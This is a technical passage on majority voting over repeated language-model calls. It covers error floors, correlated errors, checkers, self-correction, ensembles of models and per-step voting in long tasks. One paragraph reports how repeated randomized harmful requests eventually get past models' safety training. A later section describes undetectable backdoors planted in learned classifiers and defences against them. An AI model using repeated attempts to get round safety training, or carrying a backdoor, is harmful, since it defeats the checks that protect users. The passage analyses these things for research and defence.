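The prediction fails even though the calls on any one question are independent. The questions differ in difficulty, so a wrong answer is evidence that the question is hard. After one wrong answer, the next call on the same question is wrong 36 per cent of the time, instead of 16 per cent.

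A question's difficulty is a shared cause, like the shared seed discussed earlier, so the same formulas apply. The variance of the per-question accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.9-0.3)^2 = 0.0324$. Dividing it by $0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.1344$ gives a correlation of 0.24 between two calls on the same randomly chosen question. The effective number of votes is 4.0 for 101 calls and levels off at about 4.1 as the number of calls grows. The error floor is 10 per cent, the share of questions with accuracy below 1/2.

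The total error is lowest at seven votes. Adding two votes to $2n+1$ can change the result only if the existing votes split $n+1$ to $n$. For a question with accuracy $p$, the two extra votes change the probability of a correct result by

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{n+1}\,(2p-1).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones. Its power therefore shrinks much faster for the easy questions, and the benefit of further votes runs out while the hard questions are still getting worse. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes, which here gives

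$$\frac{2\ln 18}{\ln(0.21/0.09)} \approx 6.8.$$

The 18 is the ratio of $0.9 \times 0.8$ to $0.1 \times 0.4$, the share of each kind of question multiplied by the size of $2p-1$. (One of the paper's theorems has an inequality the wrong way round and would class this example as improving steadily, but the formula is correct.)

Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern with GPT-3.5. On 500 fact-checking questions, and on high-school physics questions, accuracy rose with the first few votes and then fell. When they separated the questions by whether the most frequent answer was right, accuracy rose steadily on the questions where it was right and fell steadily on the rest. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, constructs a more complicated mixture of questions for which accuracy changes direction infinitely often as votes are added.

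These figures assume that questions arrive at random. If someone who knows the model's weaknesses picks the questions, all of them may be hard. A single call is then wrong 70 per cent of the time, and a vote over 101 calls is wrong nearly every time.

### How much voting gains in practice

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) report a case of a model repeating its errors. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of people surveyed about the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and asked how each person had voted. They called each model five times per voter, for nearly 11,000 voters, at temperature 0.7. Claude gave the same answer in all five calls for 99.3 to 99.6 per cent of voters, depending on the election, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent.

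Both models were right about 85 per cent of the time in 2020. Taking a vote among the five calls can change an answer only if the calls disagree, so it could change Claude's answer for at most 0.7 per cent of people. Claude was wrong in all five calls for about 15 per cent of the 2020 voters. In every election, it also underestimated the Democratic share of men's votes by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points. For both models, the largest error for any racial group did not differ significantly between one call and five.

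Other studies find more disagreement between calls, but the gains from voting still level off. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 10,000 recorded answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems, and 256 answers to each of 500 harder problems from a benchmark called MATH-500. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports averages for three models on 150 questions, with 16 answers to each. The table compares how often one call is right, how often the vote is right, and how often at least one of the calls is right:

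| Source | Model and questions | Calls | One call | Vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* | three models, 150 questions | 16 | not given | 78.4% | 87.7% |

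On MATH-500, the vote nearly reached its final accuracy after about 64 calls. The small Llama model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems. The vote could still get 45 per cent of the problems right because the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer could be the most frequent without being a majority.

Bay and Yearick also tested whether calls on the same problem are independent. They compared five sessions of 256 calls and estimated how much more a problem's success rate varied between sessions than chance would produce. The correlation was 0.0007, so the calls behaved almost exactly like independent runs. When they pooled all the problems, the correlation was 0.40, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others.

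Fortuna and Bertalanič reached the same conclusion by estimating how often each model gave each answer to a question, then using these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes of every size up to 30, assuming independent calls. Over 650 combinations of model, task and number of calls, the predictions were off by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Increasing the number of calls from two to 30 raised the average accuracy of the votes by only 0.3 to 1.3 points on the five tasks, although the chance that at least one call was right kept rising. On GSM8K, that chance rose from 34.3 per cent with one call to 54.4 per cent with 30.

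Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when called 30 times instead of once. The others changed by between $-1.0$ and $+1.0$ points. This difference fits the early success of self-consistency, which also relied on written-out reasoning. A model that answers immediately mostly gives the same answer each time, whereas separate attempts at a long calculation can go wrong in different places.

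Voting also did little to improve accuracy on lawyers' documents. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected twelve responses to identical requests for each of 30 legal questions. Voting over three of the responses changed the accuracy of four models by between $-0.40$ and $+0.41$ points.

Raising the temperature makes the calls disagree more, but this isn't always useful. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised Qwen2.5-7B's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, a set of 30 calls more often included a right answer, but the vote was no more accurate because the additional variety consisted of wrong answers.

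Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten of the models for back-of-the-envelope estimates, like those physicists make, and combined the results with a geometric mean. About 87 per cent of the squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from a bias that a model repeated each time it was asked the same question, so even unlimited repetition could remove only about 13 per cent. Taking the median wouldn't solve this problem, because it converges on the middle of the model's own estimates, wherever the true value lies.

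### When a program can check the answers

Voting is unnecessary if a program can recognize a correct answer. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Proof assistants such as Lean are the best example. With a sound checker, one accepted answer is enough, as one "yes" is for an algorithm with one-sided error, so repetition works whenever the model's accuracy on the question is above zero. Voting almost always fails on the fact-checking question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly 34 per cent of the time, but a sound checker would almost certainly find a correct answer in 34 calls, since the probability that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million.

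For each question, the chance that all $k$ calls fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially as $k$ grows. The average of this chance over many questions can fall much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average failure rate fell roughly as a power law, meaning in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$.

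A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that the per-question accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ calls is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the questions' accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one question in 1,000 is still unsolved after 1,000 calls. If every question had accuracy 1/2, ten calls would be enough to reach that level. The questions still unsolved after $k$ calls are mostly those with accuracy below about $1/k$, which make up about $1/k$ of all questions in an even spread.

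Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of questions with accuracy $p$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero, the average failure rate after $k$ calls falls as $k^{-b}$. With $b=1/2$, for example, reducing failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many calls. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If some questions have zero accuracy, the average failure rate never falls below their share of all questions.

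The same mathematics describes attacks on a model's safety training. An attacker who sends a harmful request repeatedly, with random changes, needs only one success and can recognize it. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed such attacks on several models with 159 harmful requests. They again found that the attack's failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts for each request, while the average across requests usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average failure rate that fell faster than any power law. The attack eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average's decline.

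Most checkers are not sound. A faulty program can pass a finite set of tests, and a model trained to score answers may give a wrong one a high score. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also 1 per cent of wrong ones, and that the user returns the first answer it accepts. The probability that this answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-p)}{p+0.01\,(1-p)}.$$

With a checker that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right on 30 per cent of calls. If it is right on one call in a thousand, 91 per cent are wrong. The same calculation shows why a number that passes one round of a primality test can still be more likely composite than prime. Extra calls make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't change these percentages. If the model can never answer the question, 100 calls produce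 an accepted wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, whereas a sound checker would accept nothing.

Repeating the check helps if the checker makes new random choices each time. Two independent checks that each accept a wrong answer with probability 0.01 both accept it with probability 0.0001. But a faulty program that passes a fixed set of tests will pass them every time, just as a composite number constructed to pass the Miller–Rabin test for a fixed list of bases will pass whenever those bases are used.

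An unreliable checker can still correct the result of a vote. Chen and colleagues tested a method that discards the answers a language model rejects and takes a vote among the rest. The result converges to the most frequent accepted answer. On the question with 34 per cent right answers and 56 per cent identical wrong ones, the checker only has to accept the right answer at more than about 1.65 times the rate at which it accepts that wrong one. If it accepts the wrong answer at a higher rate than the right one, it makes the vote worse.

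### Testing whether a vote will help

The error floor depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of question, so anyone who plans to rely on voting should measure it. This takes questions with known answers and repeated calls:

1. Collect questions at random from the same source as those the system will have to answer, and find the correct answers.
2. Make $J$ separate calls on each question, with the prompt, temperature and other settings intended for real use. Turn off any cache that stores answers.
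3. For each question, record the share of calls that are right and the most frequent answer.
4. Count the questions whose most frequent answer is wrong. Their share is an estimate of the error floor.
5. To estimate the accuracy of smaller votes, draw random groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on from the recorded calls and take the vote within each group.

When questions have only two possible answers, calling the model twice on each question is enough to limit how much voting could change average accuracy. The change cannot exceed the share of questions on which one call is right and the other wrong, however many calls are in the vote. For a vote over three calls, the limit is half that share. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) also proves that a vote over three calls raises average accuracy if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than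 twice as common as pairs with none.

In the example with easy and hard questions, both calls are right 73.8 per cent of the time, one is right 20.4 per cent and neither is right 5.8 per cent. Since 20.4 is more than twice 5.8, a majority vote of three calls must be more accurate than one call. Liu's bounds put its accuracy between 86.8 and 91.7 per cent, and the true figure is 89.6. The correlation can also be calculated from the pairs, because subtracting the square of the average accuracy from the share with both right gives $0.738-0.84^2=0.0324$, the variance calculated earlier. The variance of the observed share of right answers on each question would be too high, since with few calls these shares also vary by chance. With ten calls per question, it would be about 0.043.

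Liu tried the method on two tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. On the second task, with Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2, the two calls disagreed on about 0.6 per cent of the examples, and Liu could rule out a gain of half a percentage point from three or five votes. On the first task, with Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 2, the pairs of calls showed that three votes would give a gain of at least 0.7 points. Liu then made a third call on 1,024 examples and measured a gain of 3.2 points.

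The test should compare settings at the number of votes that will be used. On the second task, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at temperature 0.2 when each was called once, but 1.04 points more accurate when each had five votes.

Two calls per question are not enough to find the error floor. In the example, the results would be consistent with any floor between 0 and about 22 per cent. Liu's other paper proves that $J$ calls per question determine the average accuracy of votes of size up to $J$, and in general nothing more, however many questions there are. Someone who plans to use a vote of size 21 should therefore make at least 21 calls per question. In the example, this would give an estimated floor of 9.7 per cent, close to the true 10. Questions with accuracy near 1/2 would need many more calls to classify, but a vote would need as many to settle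 them.

The number of questions also matters because it affects the margin of error. For a measured floor of 10 per cent, the margin is about four percentage points either way with 200 questions and about 1.3 with 2,000. Additional calls on the same questions cannot reduce this margin.

The recorded votes also show whether a close result is a sign of a wrong answer. In the example, the winning answer gets about 90 per cent of the votes on easy questions and 70 per cent on hard ones. If the system makes 101 calls and gives no answer whenever the winner has less than 80 per cent, it withholds about 98 per cent of its wrong answers and only about one in a thousand of its answers to easy questions. A rule like this would have caught almost none of Claude's wrong predictions of how people voted, because the votes for those predictions were nearly always unanimous.

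## Changing the question or the model between calls

Putting the same question to the same model repeatedly cannot help if the model usually gets it wrong, but changing the question or the model between calls might. For some mathematical functions, changing the question provably works, even when the program is deterministic and so always gives the same wrong answer to the original question.

### Self-correction

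Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, computed a function at one input from a faulty program's answers at other inputs. The simplest case is a linear function, meaning one for which $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$. Multiplication by a fixed number is an example, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. Suppose that a program $P$ should compute such a function but is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. To find $f(x)$:

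1. Draw $r$ at random from all the inputs.
2. Run $P$ on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first.
3. Repeat with a fresh $r$ each time, and take a majority vote over the differences.

If both answers in a trial are right, their difference is $f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x)$. Let $f(x)$ be $17x$ modulo 101, and suppose that $P$ always returns 0 for $x=5$, where the right answer is 85. With $r=40$, $P$ returns 58 for input 45 and 74 for input 40. The difference is $-16$, which equals 85 modulo 101.

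Since $r$ is equally likely to be any input, so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability 0.1. The two inputs are not independent, because they always differ by $x$, but the union bound doesn't need independence. A trial errs with probability at most 0.2 for *every* $x$, including those on which $P$ is always wrong. Trials with fresh $r$ are independent, so the sharper majority bound applies and gives an error of at most

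$$(4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2)^{t/2} = 0.8^t$$

after $t$ trials. For an error of one in a million, 62 trials are enough, which means 124 runs of $P$.

$P$ is wrong on a tenth of inputs, whatever the coin string. Self-correction uses random numbers to choose which inputs to run $P$ on, so the chance of error comes from the coins instead of the original input, and repetition can reduce it.

The method works if $P$ is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, since the error bound for one trial is then below 1/2. In *Lecture 12*, notes from a course by Rubinfeld, Rawangwong (2026) shows that two different linear functions agree on at most half of the inputs. A program that is right on more than three quarters of inputs is therefore close to only one linear function, which is the one to recover.

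Users can also test whether $P$ is good enough by drawing random $x$ and $y$ and checking whether $P(x)+P(y)=P(x+y)$. If this fails with probability $\delta$ below 2/9, then $P$ agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. Coppersmith showed that the limit of 2/9 matters with a program that returns 1, 0 or $-1$ when $x$ leaves a remainder of 1, 0 or 2 on division by 3. It fails the check exactly 2/9 of the time, yet the best linear approximation matches it on only a third of inputs. Passing the test doesn't prove that $P$ is close to the *intended* function. Modulo a prime, one known value is enough to check that, because $f(1)$ determines all the others.

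Self-correction requires random queries, each with a distribution that doesn't depend on $x$, and an exact rule for combining the answers into $f(x)$. Functions that allow both are called random-self-reducible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* uses a definition that lets the distribution of each query depend on the length of $x$ but on nothing else about it.

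Polynomials over a large enough finite field qualify. To evaluate a polynomial of degree $d$ at $x$, draw a random direction $b$ and run $P$ on $x+b$, $x+2b$ and so on up to $x+(d+1)b$. Each of these points is uniformly distributed. Along the line the polynomial has only one variable, so $d+1$ values determine it everywhere, including at $x$. For degree 2 the rule is

$$f(x) = 3f(x+b) - 3f(x+2b) + f(x+3b).$$

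Polynomials of higher degree require a more accurate program, because all $d+1$ answers have to be right. If $P$ is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, a trial for a quadratic is wrong at most 30 per cent of the time. For degree 4 and above, the bound is 50 per cent or more, so repeating trials is no longer guaranteed to reduce the error. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) assumes that $P$ has an error rate of at most $1/(3(d+1))$, which makes each trial right with probability at least 2/3.

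The permanent is a polynomial of this kind, so anyone with a program that computes it for nearly all matrices can compute it for every matrix. NP-complete problems are probably different. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that if an NP-complete problem had a random self-reduction that chose all its queries before seeing any answers, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy's classes are defined by formulas with more and more alternating quantifiers, and most complexity theorists expect it to have infinitely many levels.

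### Backdoors in learned models

A learned model can also be right on most inputs but wrong on a few that someone chose. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90 per cent accuracy. The seller can get any fraudulent return through with a small edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Rerunning the detector on the edited return gives the same answer, and an accuracy test on random returns will almost never include such an edit.

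The defence removes the effect of a backdoor without looking for it, by replacing a suspicious query $x$ with random ones. Randomizing the query is harder with real numbers than modulo a prime. If the inputs come from a bounded region of $n$-dimensional space, adding $x$ to a random point changes the point's distribution and may move it outside the region.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through $x$ so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region. The second point cannot be picked uniformly along the line, because in an $n$-dimensional ball centred on $x$ it would then lie within half the radius of $x$ with probability 1/2, whereas a point uniformly distributed over the ball does so with probability only $2^{-n}$. When both points have the right distribution, the model's answers there are probably good, and if the true function is linear,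 they determine its value at $x$. The user repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median.

The number of queries does not depend on $n$, while training a new linear model takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$. The guarantee covers every $x$, including any the attacker picks. But extrapolating from distant points magnifies small errors by a factor of about $n$, so the model has to be very accurate at typical points. If the noise in the data is harmless, an improved version magnifies errors less and has no systematic bias that an attacker could exploit.

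Polynomials magnify errors even more. In the 10,000-dimensional unit ball, the polynomial $1-|x|^2$, where $|x|$ is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on all but about $10^{-22}$ of the volume. A model that always returned 0 would be off by less than 0.01 on almost all of the ball, and no reasonable number of random queries would reveal its error at the centre.

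The method assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the user can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples. But the true relationship between inputs and answers must be close to linear or polynomial, or have a few dominant components of a certain kind, as small decision trees do. Nobody has shown that the tax detector's task has this structure.

Randomized smoothing is a more widely applicable defence. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, and takes a vote over the answers. This protects an input if the model answers most nearby points correctly. But an attacker who controls the training can plant a wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input $x$ without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. Queries near $x$ then add votes for the planted answer.

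### Why paraphrases are not random queries

In self-correction, adding $r$ makes the queries random and keeps their answers useful. No known operation on questions in ordinary language does both. Suppose the question is which Colombian court hears a particular kind of appeal. Paraphrases have the same answer, so combining the answers is easy, but a model that has learned the wrong court will usually name it however the question is worded. A question drawn at random from a large law exam would have a distribution that doesn't depend on the original question, but its answer wouldn't help to identify the court.

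Questions that are really arithmetic are exceptions. The sum $x+y$ equals $(x+r)+(y-r)$ for any number $r$, so a user could ask a model for many disguised versions of the same sum, though a calculator would be simpler. Vafa, who helped develop the defence against backdoors, lectured on it in April 2026. According to Alam and Saalmann, the open questions discussed at the lecture included whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way".

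Rewording can still help if the difficulty lies in the wording. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 per cent of calls for three quarters of the possible wordings, and in 20 per cent for the rest. A user who picks one wording at random and takes the majority answer over many calls is wrong a quarter of the time. If the user draws a new wording at random for every call, each call is right with probability 0.65, and the error of the majority vote tends to zero. Drawing a new seed for every run instead of sharing one gives the same improvement. But if three quarters of the wordings are bad, each call is right with probability 0.35 and the error of the vote tends to one, whereas keeping one randomly chosen wording would give the right answer a quarter of the time.

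### What changing the prompt does in practice

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, by 6 to 10 percentage points, on easy and hard questions alike. Most of the answers that changed went from right to wrong, but a minority went from wrong to right.

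A vote over those paraphrases would therefore use calls that are less accurate on average than calls with the original wording. It can make up for this only if the paraphrases fail on different occasions. People may also struggle to identify the harmful paraphrases. In the robot experiments of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), human judgments of whether a paraphrase described the same task were almost uncorrelated with how much it reduced the robot's success. However, the estimated reduction for each paraphrase was noisy because it came from about eight trials.

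For multiple-choice questions, the order and labels of the options matter as well. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models whether to flag pieces of content, then exchanged the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". These are the results for two of the models:

| Model and benchmark | Prompt | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | original | 26% | 6% |
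| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | letters exchanged | 4% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | original | 97% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | letters exchanged | 33% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | policy reworded | 49% | 1% |

The original prompt happened to suit Llama badly, and nearly any change improved Llama's results. For Gemma, the exchange mostly replaced false alarms with misses. If each call to Gemma used one of the two orders at random, it would flag 15 per cent of harmless items and miss 26 per cent of harmful ones. That would remove the effect of the letters, but with equal numbers of harmless and harmful items, single calls would be less accurate than with the original order.

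More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate, since a model can choose the same wrong answer however the options are ordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) rotated the options of each question and measured how often the chosen answer changed. Some ways of prompting made changes less frequent without a matching gain in accuracy.

Direct tests of voting over different prompts have found little benefit. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* also tried voting over three differently worded prompts on the legal questions mentioned earlier. This raised four models' accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points, somewhat more than voting over identical prompts had, but none of the changes was clearly different from zero. On another 93 questions, varied prompts lowered one model's accuracy by 1.02 points and raised another's by 0.36. For the model Terra, three varied prompts also cost more than twice as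 much as three identical ones.

In a mathematics competition for AI systems, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, to try to make their errors less correlated. This didn't help. No change to the prompts moved the score by more than about two points, whereas replacing the model gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it from 31.0 to 39.3 with the same number of votes.

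Users can check whether wording matters for their own questions by following *The Wording Effect* (2026), which keeps all the rewordings that preserve a problem's meaning and reports the worst and best accuracy next to the usual figure. If the worst and best accuracy are close, voting over rewordings has little to correct.

### Asking different models

A vote among different models works on a given question if enough of them are likely to answer it correctly. Adding weaker models can lower accuracy even if all the errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of the three is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best model when it is right. If the other two are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 92.8 per cent of the time, and the break-even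 point is 75 per cent.

In practice, different models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, which was better than 11 of the models but worse than the most accurate one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent. The models' average was 74.6 per cent, and a vote among 15 independent models with that average would have scored about 98 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

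At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group as a whole contains the knowledge needed to answer the questions but that no vote can extract it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because each question had four options, and at least one of fifteen programs guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Li and Hai (2026) measured the correlations directly in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Like Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, they assumed that each vote depends on a hidden, normally distributed score. For repeated calls to the same model, the scores had an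 average correlation of 0.84 and a median of 1.00. Between open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

The correlation between repeated calls, like Bay and Yearick's pooled correlation, mostly reflects differences in difficulty between items rather than shared randomness. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.84 gives an error floor of 17.9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 13.9 per cent. Under these assumptions, even unlimited equally accurate models from different families would remove less than a third of the errors.

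Studies disagree about whether it helps to choose models from different companies. Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them on medical questions. The difference was smaller on the general-knowledge test MMLU, at about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 between them. After adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between being in the same family and making the same errors on items that should be rejected. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy explains part of this, because two models as accurate as Opus and Gemini must agree on at least 77 per cent of questions.

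Mixing models helps most when they are all strong and their errors differ. For the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues built a group by repeatedly adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the right answer. A group of five from four families was wrong 16.3 per cent of the time. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, were wrong 17.0 per cent of the time, which was no better than the best model alone. On MMLU, a group of six built by the first method was wrong 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for the six most accurate models. On the medical questions, a method that put too much weight on variety picked models with only 66 or 67 per cent accuracy and lost the whole advantage. Its error levelled off at about 17.3 per cent. For film reviews, there was little room for improvement because the models were already at least 91 per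 cent accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.90.

For these groups, a program chose the answer that had most often been right in labelled examples where the models gave the same combination of answers, instead of taking a simple vote. Thirteen yes-or-no models can give 8,192 combinations, many of them rare, and using all 13 on MMLU raised the error to about 17.1 per cent.

Correlation also affects how many votes a decision should require. Suppose each of five models approves a bad computer program with probability 1/4. If their errors are independent, all five approve it about 0.1 per cent of the time. If their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, all five approve it about 5 per cent of the time, so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that the program is good.

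Li and Hai used half of their items to choose how many approvals to require, minimizing the expected loss from wrong acceptances and rejections, and tested the choice on the other half. A simple majority gave a loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, while treating errors as independent, reduced this to 52.5. Accounting for correlations between errors changed the threshold in 41 per cent of cases and reduced the loss to 50.8. More than four fifths of the reduction therefore came from weighing the two kinds of error, which does not require measuring correlations.

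## Voting inside long tasks and alignment schemes

If an AI agent's task consists of ten sub-decisions that each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the task fails with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6 per cent.

Voting on every sub-decision greatly reduces this. When each call errs with probability $e$, a majority of three errs if two or three of the calls do, which has probability

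$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 3e^2-2e^3.$$

For $e=0.01$, each vote fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, so at least one of the ten votes fails about 0.3 per cent of the time. Voting triples the number of calls and makes failure about 32 times less likely.

The same vote raises the error to 0.78 on an input where $e$ is 0.7, as it did for the hard questions earlier. One such sub-decision can make voting harmful for the whole task. If nine sub-decisions have $e=0.01$ and the tenth has $e=0.7$, the task succeeds 27 per cent of the time without voting and 22 per cent with it.

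Correlated errors are harmful within a vote but not between sub-decisions. Voting gains nothing over a single call if the three calls always fail together. But when the ten sub-decisions always fail together, the task fails only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent when they fail independently. If each sub-decision is put to a vote that fails 0.03 per cent of the time, the union bound limits the task's failure rate to 0.3 per cent, however the sub-decisions are related.

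Where the votes take place also matters. Running the whole task three times and voting on the final results uses the same 30 calls but fails 2.6 per cent of the time. With 100 sub-decisions, voting on each one still succeeds 97 per cent of the time, while a single whole run is right only 37 per cent of the time and at least two of three runs are right only 30 per cent.

### A vote counter that makes mistakes

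These figures assume that nothing goes wrong in counting the votes. In 1952 von Neumann studied circuits in which every component sometimes fails, including the ones that count votes. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, describe the method. A gate takes three bits and outputs the majority, but with probability $g$ it outputs the opposite. If each input is independently wrong with probability $e$, the output is wrong with probability

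$$g+(1-2g)(3e^2-2e^3).$$

This is never less than $g$. If $e$ and $g$ are both 0.01, the output is wrong 1.03 per cent of the time, so the vote is slightly less reliable than a single input.

Von Neumann noticed that the method stops working altogether when $g$ reaches 1/6. To see why, let $b=1-2e$, the probability of a right input minus that of a wrong one. The gate changes $b$ to

$$(1-2g)\,\frac{3b-b^3}{2}.$$

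When $b$ is small, the vote multiplies it by about 3/2 and the gate's own errors multiply it by $1-2g$, so $b$ grows only if $g$ is below 1/6. If $g$ is 1/6 or more, each further layer of voting brings the output closer to a coin toss. For smaller $g$, the error settles at a fixed level, which is 14.6 per cent when $g=0.1$.

Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas made of three-input gates of any kind, where a formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman found the limit for every odd number of inputs. For five inputs it is 7/30, or about 23 per cent.

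An AI system can usually avoid this problem by counting identical answers with an ordinary program, which hardly ever miscounts. The problem returns if the system uses a language model to group answers by meaning or to pick the best one. If that model is wrong 5 per cent of the time even when the votes clearly favour the right answer, adding voters cannot reduce the error below 5 per cent.

### A million steps without an error

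Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at every step on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had asked a single model to write out the whole solution, and success rates fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

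Their system, MAKER, makes separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy that solves the puzzle. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each call returns the next move and the resulting position. The program counts votes for each pair of move and position under the lead-by-$k$ rule described earlier, and passes the winning position to the next step.

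Suppose that each call is right with probability 0.99 and that all wrong calls give the same answer, which is the worst case. The lead-by-$k$ formula then gives these results for a million steps:

| Lead required, $k$ | Chance that one step goes wrong | Chance of a million steps without an error | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
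| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Increasing the lead by one vote takes about one more call per step and divides the error rate by 99. The required lead therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of six, a task of a billion steps would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

Before the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on random samples of steps and found that the rates did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle. By the formula, the model's error rate was therefore between about 0.02 and 0.36 per cent per step. At one error in 1,000 steps, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting is less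 than one in $10^{455}$. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent.

The full run solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Most steps needed only three valid votes, and the number of steps still undecided fell exponentially with further votes.

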